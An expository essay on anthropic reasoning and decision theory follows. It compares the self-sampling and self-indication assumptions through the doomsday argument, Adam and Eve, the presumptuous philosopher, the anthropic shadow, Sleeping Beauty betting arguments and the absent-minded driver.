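A dungeon has a hundred numbered cells. A mindless machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, one in each remaining cell. You find yourself in a cell, knowing all this but unable to see your number. The example comes from Bostrom (2001), *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*.

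Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. You give heads and tails one half each, then divide each half equally among the people who exist on that outcome. Cell 1 after tails gets 1/2, and each of the hundred cells after heads gets 1/200. If you step outside and see that you were in cell 1, your credence in heads falls to 1/101. Lewis's Beauty makes the same calculation when she has a hundred awakenings and learns that it is the first day.

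Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each world by the number of observers in it who could be you. There are a hundred such people if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so your credence in heads starts at 100/101. Once you learn that you are in cell 1, only one person in each world could be you, so your credence in heads drops to 1/2.

To state both rules in general, let P(w) be your credence in world w on ordinary evidence, before you consider your own place in it. Let C be the number of observers in w who belong to your reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn. Let D be the number who have exactly your evidence. Then

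$$P_{SSA}(w \mid \text{my evidence}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{D}{C} \qquad\qquad P_{SIA}(w \mid \text{my evidence}) \propto P(w)\,D$$

The sign ∝ means you work out the quantity for every world and then scale the results to sum to 1. Bostrom treats SIA as an assumption added to SSA, and SIA multiplies each world's prior by C. Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that C then cancels, leaving the formula on the right.

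### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA's results can depend heavily on whom you count in the reference class C. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines that God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10. On tails he creates the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had only a 1 in 100 chance of being human on tails, and SSA gives heads a probability of 0.99. If they don't belong, it gives one half. The probability SSA gives to heads therefore depends on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to count, even though you already know that you are human. SIA gives one half in either case.

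The same choice affects Beauty's credence. A halfer who uses SSA counts only Beauty's own awakenings in the experiment. If Beauty instead counts every human awakening, the extra awakening on tails barely changes C but doubles D, so her credence in heads falls to almost exactly one third.

Two arguments support SSA. If 90 of the dungeon's hundred cells are blue on the outside and 10 are red, and all are occupied, a prisoner should surely assign a 90 per cent probability to being in a blue one. Bostrom also argues for SSA from cosmology. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including every mistaken one, so the fact that someone has observed a result fits any theory. Scientists therefore need a rule for what they themselves should expect to see if a theory is true, and SSA supplies one by setting the probability of an observation equal to the fraction of observers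 who make it.

### The doomsday argument

About 60 billion people were born before you, on Bostrom's estimate. Take two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be, 200 billion or 200 trillion, and suppose that after thinking about asteroids and nuclear war you find them equally likely. If you are a random pick from all humans, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 divided by the total. So

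$$P(\text{200 billion} \mid \text{my rank}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}}{\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}+\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2\times10^{14}}} = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 0.999$$

Even an optimist who initially gave the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent would raise that to 98 per cent. This is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. The shift doesn't depend on any evidence about asteroids or weapons.

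SIA removes it. Write N for the total number of humans and r for your birth rank. SIA multiplies the prior for each total by N, because a longer history contains more people who might have been you, and the chance of your particular rank then divides by N:

$$P_{SIA}(N \mid r) \;\propto\; P(N)\times N\times\frac{1}{N} \;=\; P(N) \qquad \text{for } N \geq r$$

You rule out any total number of humans smaller than your own birth rank and otherwise keep the opinion you had. Both hypotheses include exactly one 60-billionth human, so being that human doesn't favour either.

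Whether this is a solution or a trick depends on whether your existence is evidence. Olum compares two experiments, each with a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks 10 people at random for heads or 1,000 for tails. If she picks you, you should strongly suspect tails, since tails gave you a hundred times the chance of being picked. In the other, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, so your taking part is no evidence about the coin. Existing is like being picked at random under SIA and like having a promised place under SSA. Olum objects that the experimenter cannot promise everyone a place. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand people would not have been there on heads, so they can't all reason as though their presence was guaranteed.

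He adds an argument from continuity. Suppose tails creates ten billion people, and we lower the number created on heads step by step. On SSA, before anyone looks at a room number, the credence in heads stays at one half until heads creates nobody, when it drops to zero. On SIA, it shrinks smoothly as the number falls. The obvious objection to SIA is that possible people don't wait in a pool to be picked. A halfer made much the same point about Beauty, who could never have found herself asleep.

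Even without SIA, there are reasons to distrust the doomsday argument. Neal supposes that archaeologists discover a hundred billion extra people in ancient China. By the argument's reasoning, this raises your birth rank and the smallest plausible total number of humans, which roughly doubles the odds that humanity will colonize the galaxy. If our descendants will put computers in their brains before they colonize the galaxy, and the reference class excludes such beings, the argument may not count against colonization at all. Bostrom accepts that the argument also fails if there are many alien civilizations that last for different lengths of time, because you were then more likely to be born into a long-lasting one. Neal points out that the argument still shifts some probability toward an early end for humanity if you are unsure how long civilizations typically last.

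Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tries to derive a forecast that SIA cannot cancel by averaging over how observers might be distributed in space. He concludes that favouring more observers overall does not change the number expected locally, and puts the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent a year, or roughly 18 per cent over a century. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines an argument related to the doomsday argument, which starts from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live. He argues that this version avoids the doomsday argument's main flaw, but that we can still resist it.

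### Adam and the wounded deer

In Bostrom's best-known problem for SSA, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they are certain that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have no child if a wounded deer limps past their cave this morning, and to have one otherwise. Adam then waits for the deer instead of hunting.

The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. Let the total population be 2 if it comes and 2 billion if it doesn't. Adam knows that he is one of the first two people. On SSA this was certain if the deer comes, and had a probability of 2 in 2 billion, or one in a billion, if it doesn't. The odds are therefore

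$$\frac{P(\text{deer})}{P(\text{no deer})} = \frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.9999 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 100{,}000$$

Adam should be about 99.999 per cent sure that the deer will appear, and he can use the same reasoning every morning. Eve can apply it to a past event by resolving to have a child unless the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled is the queen of spades. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the factor of a billion cancels, and the probability that the deer will appear returns to one in ten thousand.

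Bostrom replies that Adam has no magical powers, although he seems to. Adam's resolution indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. If a real Adam had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come, since his resolution would not have changed where the nearby deer were. An observer outside the reference class who knew all the same facts about the world would put the probability of a deer at one in ten thousand. Adam would have reasoned well and been wrong, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue. He may realize that later generations would disagree with him, but he doesn't know that there will be any.

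This removes the need for magic, because an act can be evidence for something it doesn't cause, as in Newcomb's problem. Olum still finds the position strained, because we would have to believe that such a plan will bring about the result if we carry it out, and also that it would not have worked if we don't.

The forecast itself is harder to defend. If ten thousand separate worlds each had an Adam who made the resolution, about one Adam would see a deer, though all of them would have been nearly certain of seeing one. The comparison with the prisoners doesn't help, because ninety prisoners with the same evidence as the unlucky ten win their bets, while hardly anyone with Adam's evidence does. The billions of descendants never have to forecast the deer, so their successes elsewhere don't improve his forecast.

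A defender of SSA can object that those ten thousand worlds are imaginary. If they all existed, the reference class would include everyone in them, and SSA would give Adam a probability of roughly one in ten thousand. The arithmetic is right, and Leslie accepts that in one-off cases we must stop asking which bets would pay if the experiment were repeated. But then Adam's forecast about a deer outside his cave depends on whether other Edens exist where he can never reach them.

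The Quantum Joe case shows how SSA can conflict with known chances. Joe is alone in the universe. His device has a one-in-ten chance of printing a zero, and if it prints any other digit, a machine will make ten thousand clones of him. On SSA, he should be 99.9 per cent sure of a zero. Bostrom says that Joe's knowledge of his own position is inadmissible evidence, so Lewis's principle that credence should match the known chance doesn't apply. Lewis said the same about Beauty's knowledge that it is Monday, and the objection to his argument applies here too, because Joe's device hasn't run yet.

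Bostrom calls these results deeply counterintuitive and suggests narrowing the reference class. If Adam's class leaves out his descendants, he was bound to be one of the first two people whether or not he has any, and the deer's chance is ordinary again. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue against Olum that a developed theory of this kind lets one reject both the doomsday argument and SIA. Neal objects that narrow classes can make people disagree even when they share all their information, as a halfer Beauty disagrees with a visitor who finds her awake.

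### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA also has a consequence that is hard to accept. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that they find equally plausible. The first implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

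She would still favour the second theory if the experiment supported the first. Suppose the chance of getting that result through error or fraud is one in a million. The odds in favour of the second theory would start at a trillion to one and fall to a million to one.

Olum is prepared to side with the philosopher. If both kinds of universe existed and we wondered which kind we were in, everyone would agree that we were almost certainly in a large one, and he thinks we should treat possible observers in the same way as actual ones. But he also suggests that theories may deserve less initial credence the more observers they posit. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar tenfold tomorrow, you refuse, and you still refuse if he promises ten million dollars, because your trust in him falls at least as fast as his promise grows. If initial credence in a theory falls in proportion to the size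 of the universe it describes, this cancels the advantage the philosopher gives to larger universes.

If this discount applied to every large number of observers, including future humans, it would divide P(N) by N and bring back the doomsday argument. Olum applies it to the size of the universe, and a defender has to explain why it shouldn't apply to a long human future. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also objects that there is no compelling evidence for SIA apart from its usefulness against doomsday. That objection gives too little credit to Olum's argument about guaranteed places, which he makes without mentioning doomsday.

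Neal separates theories that disagree about the density of observers from theories that disagree about the size of the universe. His example of the first kind is the astronomer L. S. Marochnik's proposal that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region holds a tenth of the stars, and that a rival theory allows planets everywhere. With even priors, SIA starts Marochnik's theory at odds of 1 to 10, because it implies fewer observers. When astronomers find that the Sun lies in the region, the odds return to even. Under SSA, the odds start even and rise to 10 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory, which seems appropriate after a successful prediction.

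To test this, Neal imagines a few beings made of plasma in the atmosphere of every star, including ours. When they discover humans near their star, they count this against Marochnik's theory, which makes planets rare. When they learn where the Sun is, they return to even odds. They agree with SIA without having counted themselves. Similarly, a biologist who wonders whether a fish lives only in acidic lakes learns nothing from finding it in one, because it would be there whether or not it also lived in other lakes. SSA users can restore agreement by putting humans and plasma beings in one class, but their answer then depends on how many plasma beings there are.

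No such test supports the philosopher when the theories differ about the size of the universe. Neal thinks intuition is a poor guide here, because human experience gives us no basis for choosing a prior for a universe of a certain size. That seems a fair reason to doubt that the case refutes SIA, though the trillion-to-one odds remain just as hard to believe.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

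Neal prefers to drop both assumptions. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, requires you to condition on everything you know except which person in the world is you. You ask how probable it is, under each theory, that at least one person has exactly your memories.

The details matter. Suppose you join an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, every number being equally likely beforehand. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject tossed this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as likely as one. Now add that this subject has your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding. Hardly anybody fits that description, so twenty subjects give almost exactly twenty times the chance that somebody does. In general, if each of n observers has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the probability that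 at least one does is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon$$

This is proportional to n, so the rule agrees with SIA without a reference class. It gives Beauty one third for the same reason that Titelbaum's fly example moves double halfers towards that answer, and Neal endorses the result. It also leaves the doomsday prior unchanged, since the chance that someone with your memories and birth rank exists does not depend on how many people come later.

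Another of Neal's examples shows why he thinks his rule is cleaner. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria on Earth as humans. Under SSA, the odds that bacteria are secretly intelligent fall by that factor, because if they were, you would probably have been a bacterium. SIA first raises the odds by the same factor and then cancels the increase. Neal's rule needs neither adjustment, because the intelligence of bacteria makes no difference to whether someone with your memories exists.

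The rule still favours theories with more people like you, so Neal inherits part of the philosopher's problem. He argues that for the density of life the preference has a limit, because your memories include never having met an alien. Let p measure how easily intelligent species arise, and let kp be the number of other species that we would expect to have contacted or colonized Earth by now. The probability that someone with your memories exists is then proportional to

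$$p\,e^{-kp}$$

Raising p makes your observations more likely until kp reaches 1. Beyond that, it makes them less likely, because with more neighbours you would be less likely to have seen no aliens. Neal therefore finds it unsurprising that we have seen none, and would not be very surprised if we found some.

His rule has trouble with exact duplicates. He estimates that there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so the rule still works in an ordinary large universe. In an infinite universe, every theory implies that somebody has your memories, so the rule no longer lets you learn from observation in the usual way. Two runs of a program on identical inputs cause the same problem on a small scale, because one run already makes it certain that those memories exist and a second run doesn't change that probability.

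### Does having survived tell us anything about the risk?

A civilization forecasting its own survival can only draw on a past in which it survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this distorts estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions based on how often these events have happened. Nobody can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing, so the paper concludes that we systematically underestimate how frequent such events are. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that the historical record is biased in this way.

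Suppose the chance per century of a catastrophe that kills everyone is either 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and you initially find these equally likely. A century passes and you are still here. Ćirković and colleagues are right about raw counts, since survivors count zero such catastrophes whichever risk is real. One might infer that survival tells you nothing about the risk, because you could not have observed anything else, and that your credence in the higher risk should therefore stay at one half.

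Bayes' theorem gives a different answer. Survival had a probability of 0.9 on the lower risk and 0.5 on the higher, so

$$P(\text{higher risk} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.9} \approx 0.36$$

On this calculation Thomas is right, because your existence lowers the credence from 0.50 to 0.36. Your forecast of a catastrophe in the next century should therefore be about 24 per cent. The shadow reasoning is correct that the clean record adds nothing further, but it takes your existence for granted and so leaves the forecast at 30 per cent.

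The shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets, because some will then survive on either hypothesis and the rules give different answers. The table shows the credence in the higher risk after one century, assuming that each surviving planet has as many people after the century as before it.

| Rule | One inhabited planet | Very many inhabited planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, reference class of people alive now | 0.36 | 0.50 |
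| SSA, class also includes people who lived before the century | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| SIA or Neal's rule | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In the top right cell, everyone in the reference class is a survivor whichever hypothesis is true, so having survived is no evidence for either. This is the strongest version of the anthropic shadow, and it depends on excluding the dead from the reference class. The problem also gets worse with time. After ten centuries without a catastrophe, SIA puts the probability of the higher-risk hypothesis below 0.3 per cent, while SSA with a reference class of survivors leaves it at 50 per cent.

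A long record of survival is evidence only about dangers that were present throughout it. Thousands of centuries without a fatal asteroid are some evidence about the risk from asteroids, but very little about the risk from weapons that are less than a century old. Olum makes the same point about forecasts based on the age of our species, arguing that our survival depends on how well we handle the ability to destroy ourselves now that we have it.

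## What the probability is for: bets, scores and policies

Philosophers have tried to settle what Beauty should believe by scoring her forecasts, selling her bets or giving her buttons to press, and then asking which credence serves her best. This works for an ordinary forecaster, because a proper scoring rule gives her the best expected score when she reports what she believes. But Beauty makes one forecast if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so whoever scores her must decide whether to count the second one.

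### Scoring a forecast once or twice

Suppose Beauty reports a probability r for heads whenever she wakes, and the researchers penalize her by Brier's rule. Her awakenings feel alike, so she reports the same number at each. If the researchers charge her once per experiment, her expected penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 = \left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

which is smallest at r = 1/2. If they charge her at every awakening, she pays twice after tails:

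$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2r^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(r-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If Beauty is charged at every awakening, her expected charge is smallest at r = 1/3. Over a hundred experiments, the expected total charge is 37.5 if she says "one half" and 33.3 if she says "one third". If she is charged only once per experiment, the totals are 25 and about 27.8.

Each answer is correct for its own way of keeping score, but a halfer has reason to deny that this settles the dispute. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and that an employer doubles a forecaster's penalty on dry days. By the same calculation, she does best to announce a one-third chance of rain, although the chance is still one half, so the employer's rule is improper. A thirder will answer that nobody doubled Beauty's penalty, because she made two forecasts and received the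 normal penalty for each. Halfers and thirders thus still disagree about whether to count experiments or awakenings, which determines whether her second penalty is an extra charge on one forecast or the normal penalty for another.

Beauty doesn't have to change her mind when her forecasts are scored, either. Brier's rule is proper, so a halfer and a thirder each expect their own probability to minimize the penalty on the present forecast. If they also consider how the researchers combine the penalties, each may announce the other's number. Suppose the researchers average the penalties within an experiment, so that each forecast after tails counts for half. A thirder then minimizes ⅓(1 − r)² + ⅔ × ½r² and announces one half. If the researchers add the penalties instead, a halfer who expects to make the same forecast on both days after tails minimizes ½(1 − r)² + ½ × 2r² and announces one third.

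So the two ways of scoring restate the dispute without resolving it, but they do show which figure is best to report for a given use. If the bridge program were in Beauty's position, its operators would do best with a report of one third if they staked money on its figure every time it ran, and one half if they staked money only once per experiment.

### A sure loss for halfers

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) recounts one that Christopher Hitchcock published against halfers in 2004. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer considers all these prices fair and would be eager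 to buy at slightly lower ones.

If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday ticket and gains 10 on Monday. If it lands tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday ticket but loses 10 on Monday and another 10 on Tuesday. Either way, she loses 5 overall. A thirder avoids this guaranteed loss by refusing the ticket offered on waking, because it costs 10 and she thinks it is worth only a third of 20, or about 6.67.

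A similar trap for thirders requires a bookmaker who knows more than Beauty does. On Sunday he sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads. On Monday only, he sells her one for 20 that pays 30 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. She again loses 5 either way. If he didn't know the day, he would have to sell the tails ticket on Tuesday as well, and she would gain 5 whenever the coin landed tails. If Beauty knows that he makes this offer only on Mondays, she will realize that it is Monday when he makes it. Her credence in tails then falls to one half and she declines. Hitchcock's trap for halfers doesn't require the bookmaker to know more than Beauty, since he could sleep and forget along with her and still make every offer correctly.

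Kai Draper and Joel Pust noticed in 2008 that Hitchcock's argument assumes something about how Beauty decides. Frank Arntzenius had already observed that a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) values bets differently. When she considers buying the heads ticket, she treats her purchase as evidence that she also buys it on any other day she wakes. If the coin landed tails, she therefore expects to lose 20 and not 10. Even with a credence of one half in heads, her expected gain is

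$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 20 = -5$$

so she declines, and the trap fails. It works only against a halfer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and considers each purchase separately.

Draper and Pust found another set of bets that guarantees a loss for halfers like Lewis, who raise their credence in heads to two thirds when they learn that it is Monday. It starts with Hitchcock's Sunday ticket. On Monday, the bookmaker tells Beauty what day it is and offers her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on heads. She now considers this fair, and she again loses 5 however the coin landed. Because she will place this bet only once, CDT and EDT agree about it. Double halfers avoid this loss, since their credence in heads stays at one half.

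### Two pairings that agree with the best plan

In 2010 Briggs proved that neither a thirder who follows CDT nor a halfer who follows EDT can fall into a trap of this kind, provided that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. The reason is easy to see in the arithmetic. Let a bet gain X(w) each time Beauty accepts it in world w, where she wakes N(w) times, and let P(w) be the ordinary probability of that world. The two Beauties accept the bet when these sums are positive:

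$$\text{EDT halfer: } \sum_w P(w)\,\big[N(w)\,X(w)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{CDT thirder: } \sum_w \big[P(w)\,N(w)\big]\,X(w)$$

The sums are equal because a halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT each count the awakenings once, the halfer when she works out what the bet is worth and the thirder when she works out how probable each world is. A halfer who follows CDT never counts them, and a thirder who follows EDT counts them in both calculations.

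*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a game that shows how much Beauty can lose through the miscounting. She presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 3 after heads, Right pays 2 at each awakening after tails, and any other press pays nothing. In another version, Left pays 5 after heads. The table gives the value each Beauty assigns to each button and which one she then presses. The bottom row gives the expected total from always pressing the same button, calculated before the experiment, which economists call the ex ante view.

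| | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | 1 against 4/3: Right | 5/3 against 4/3: Left |
| Halfer with EDT | 3/2 against 2: Right | 5/2 against 2: Left |
| Halfer with CDT | 3/2 against 1: Left (a mistake) | 5/2 against 1: Left |
| Thirder with EDT | 1 against 8/3: Right | 5/3 against 8/3: Right (a mistake) |
| Best plan, ex ante | 3/2 against 2: Right | 5/2 against 2: Left |

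Conitzer proves that the top row of this table is an instance of a general result. A game is additive if nothing Beauty does affects when she wakes or what she knows later, and if each choice adds its own amount to the total regardless of her other choices. In every additive game, a thirder who follows CDT chooses whatever maximizes the expected total ex ante. The proof splits this expected total into contributions from individual awakenings, each weighted by the chance of the coin result that leads to that awakening. A thirder's credences in the awakenings she can't tell apart are proportional to those chances. The theorem holds even if Beauty has different information at different awakenings. It also implies that additive bets can't form a Dutch book against her, because she could refuse every bet and lose nothing, which is better than any plan that is sure to lose.

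### Betting to make wealth grow

These arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximize her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that this is a bad goal for someone who bets repeatedly with the same money. If Beauty can bet any fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds, on Sunday and at each awakening, she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything every time. This multiplies her money by four on average, but half the time she ends up with eight times her money and half the time with nothing. If she repeats the experiment often enough, she is sure to go bankrupt.

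Abramowitz's Beauty maximizes the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. She bets nothing on Sunday, because a fair bet on a fair coin can only slow her growth. Suppose she stakes a fraction b on tails whenever she wakes. The typical growth factor per experiment, calculated on Sunday, and the growth factor per bet, calculated by a thirder who has just woken, are

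$$(1-b)^{1/2}\,(1+b)^{2\times 1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-b)^{1/3}\,(1+b)^{2/3}$$

The expression on the right is the one on the left raised to the power of two thirds, so both are largest at the same stake, b = 1/3. At that stake her wealth grows by about 9 per cent per experiment. The stake equals a thirder's credence in tails minus her credence in heads, which is what the Kelly criterion prescribes at even odds. A halfer who considers one bet at a time has equal credence in heads and tails, so she stakes nothing.

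Abramowitz also shows that a thirder who accepts only bets with a growth factor above 1 can never suffer a sure loss, while a halfer with the same policy can. One pair of bets costs the halfer a tiny fraction of her wealth if the coin lands heads and about a ninth if it lands tails.

This strengthens the case against halfers who follow CDT but doesn't affect the case against those who follow EDT. A halfer who expects to stake the same fraction on both tails days would multiply by (1 + b) twice for tails and arrive at the Sunday formula. The result is also closer to Conitzer's theorem than it looks, because the logarithm of Beauty's wealth is a sum with one term for each bet. Her game is therefore additive when we measure her payoff in log wealth.

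### Bad payoffs from good credences

When an agent's payoff is not the sum of separate payoffs for each choice, we can infer little about her credences from a poor result. In 2013 James Shaw devised a game in which a thirder who follows CDT presses a button that earns her 200 dollars, although always pressing the other button would have earned 250 on average. Shaw counted this against thirders. Conitzer answered with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times with no memory of the other days, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and 100 if she presses it three times.

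A causal reasoner presses Right today if she is confident that she does the same thing on both of the other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her payment from 200 dollars to 300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing it today raises her payment from nothing to 100. Since every day is alike, she presses Right every day and receives 100 dollars instead of the 200 she would receive by always pressing Left. Her credences can't explain the loss, because everyone agrees that she should give each day one third.

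A mistaken credence can even help her. Suppose a biased coin selects this game 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise selects a simple game that pays 100 dollars for each press of Left. A Beauty who thinks the bias runs the other way will always press Left and earn 201 dollars on average, while a Beauty with the right credence will earn 99. Conitzer concludes that betting arguments are some evidence for thirders within additive games but do not settle the matter. A committed halfer can say that Beauty, once awake, no longer has any reason to care about what looked best on Sunday.

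Briggs's proof assumed that all awakenings are exactly alike. Conitzer drops that assumption, which creates a further difficulty for halfers who rely on EDT. In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

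Suppose she wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. These are equally likely, and since Beauty wakes twice in every case, halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore two thirds. A causal reasoner values the ticket at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she buys it in the white room she would also buy it in the black one, since the two situations are mirror images. If the coin landed "opposite" she expects to gain 9 twice, so her expected gain is

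$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 24 = 4$$

and she buys. If the coin landed "grey", she gains 22 on the Sunday ticket and loses 24 on the other. If it landed "opposite", she loses 20 and gains 9 twice. She is 2 poorer in every case.

Beauty's mistake is to judge the purchase in the black room from a biased selection of cases. Seeing white has ruled out the world in which she wakes in a black room and then a grey one, the only world where buying in the black room loses money. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this denial unreasonable, and supposes that a brain scan has shown Beauty that a room's colour doesn't influence her decisions. Memory loss isn't essential, because two psychologically identical women who share a bank account suffer the same loss if one wakes only in white rooms and the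 other only in black.

### The absent-minded driver

In Beauty's game the number of awakenings depends only on the coin, but in a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997, the number of times the agent has to choose depends on what he does. A driver leaves a bar and takes a road with two junctions that look the same to him. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 0, leaving it at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

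Suppose first that he can't randomize. He must then do the same thing at both junctions, so his best plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches a junction, he knows that this plan takes him past both, and he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving the road now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

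If he can randomize, let p be the probability that he continues at a junction. The value of his plan, calculated at the bar, is

$$V(p) = p^2\times 1 + p(1-p)\times 4 + (1-p)\times 0 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With this plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three. A thirder weights each place by how often he is there, so his credence that he is at the first junction is

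$$\frac{1}{1+2/3} = \frac{3}{5}$$

Suppose he follows CDT and treats what he does at the other junction as fixed. Leaving now is worth ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5. If he continues and this is the first junction, he will face the second, where his plan is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. If this is the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made at the bar.

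Now suppose that he keeps the credence of 3/5 but treats his choice as settling what he does at both junctions. He picks a new probability q of continuing, and values it at

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\,(4q-3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}\,\big(q + 4(1-q)\big) = \tfrac{8}{5} + \tfrac{6}{5}q - \tfrac{9}{5}q^2$$

This is largest at q = 1/3, where it gives an expected payoff of 9/5. But if he continues with probability 1/3 at both junctions, his average payoff is V(1/3) = 1, which is worse than 4/3. He exits too readily because he has counted the second junction twice, once in his credence and once in what he thinks he controls. His credence of 3/5 that he is at the first junction is also now too low, because a driver who continues only a third of the time is there more often than that. His credence and his plan are consistent with each other only when he continues with probability 4/9, which gives an average payoff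 of 32/27, or about 1.19.

A double halfer who follows EDT avoids this mistake. Every journey passes at least one junction, so reaching one gives him no reason to change the probabilities of the possible journeys. If he treats his choice as applying at both junctions, he maximizes 4q − 3q² again and continues with probability 2/3. He still values his prospects at 4/3. The thirder's valuation rises from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at the first junction he sees, even though he was certain he would see one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noted that such a driver would accept 4/3 to call off the trip before he set out but refuse the same offer on the road.

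In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer colleagues who thought they had resolved the problem. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry held that the driver controls only his action at the junction where he is, and that he can coordinate his two choices only before he sets out. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two separate agents who take each other's behaviour as given. That game has a solution in which one agent always leaves the road and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The real driver can't achieve this because he has no way to assign the roles. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" convinces a driver that a change of mind now is no evidence about what he does at an identical junction. They think that several ways of analysing the problem are reasonable, and that theory can only clarify the logic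 of each.

They also put the problem in terms of a program that the driver follows at each junction. He may keep it or replace it with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. Keeping the original seems sensible if it was the best program to begin with, but a driver with a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first junction calculates that a replacement that continues with probability 1/3 is worth 9/5 and the original only 8/5.

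Here the driver really can control a later junction, so he isn't making the same mistake. A replacement made at the first junction is still running at the second, so it acts as a small memory that the forgetful driver lacked. Judged from the bar, a plan to make the replacement with probability 1/4 at each junction is worth 1.375. This is slightly more than the 4/3 from the original program, which was best only for a driver who could not rewrite it.

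### How hard it is to find a good plan

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study the two successful pairings for any game in which a single player forgets. They call a plan an equilibrium if the player never wants to depart from it when she reaches a decision. The best ex ante plan is always an equilibrium both for a thirder with CDT and for a double halfer with EDT. Their definition of EDT treats a change of plan as evidence only about situations that look exactly like the present one, which is the assumption that Conitzer considers unreasonable.

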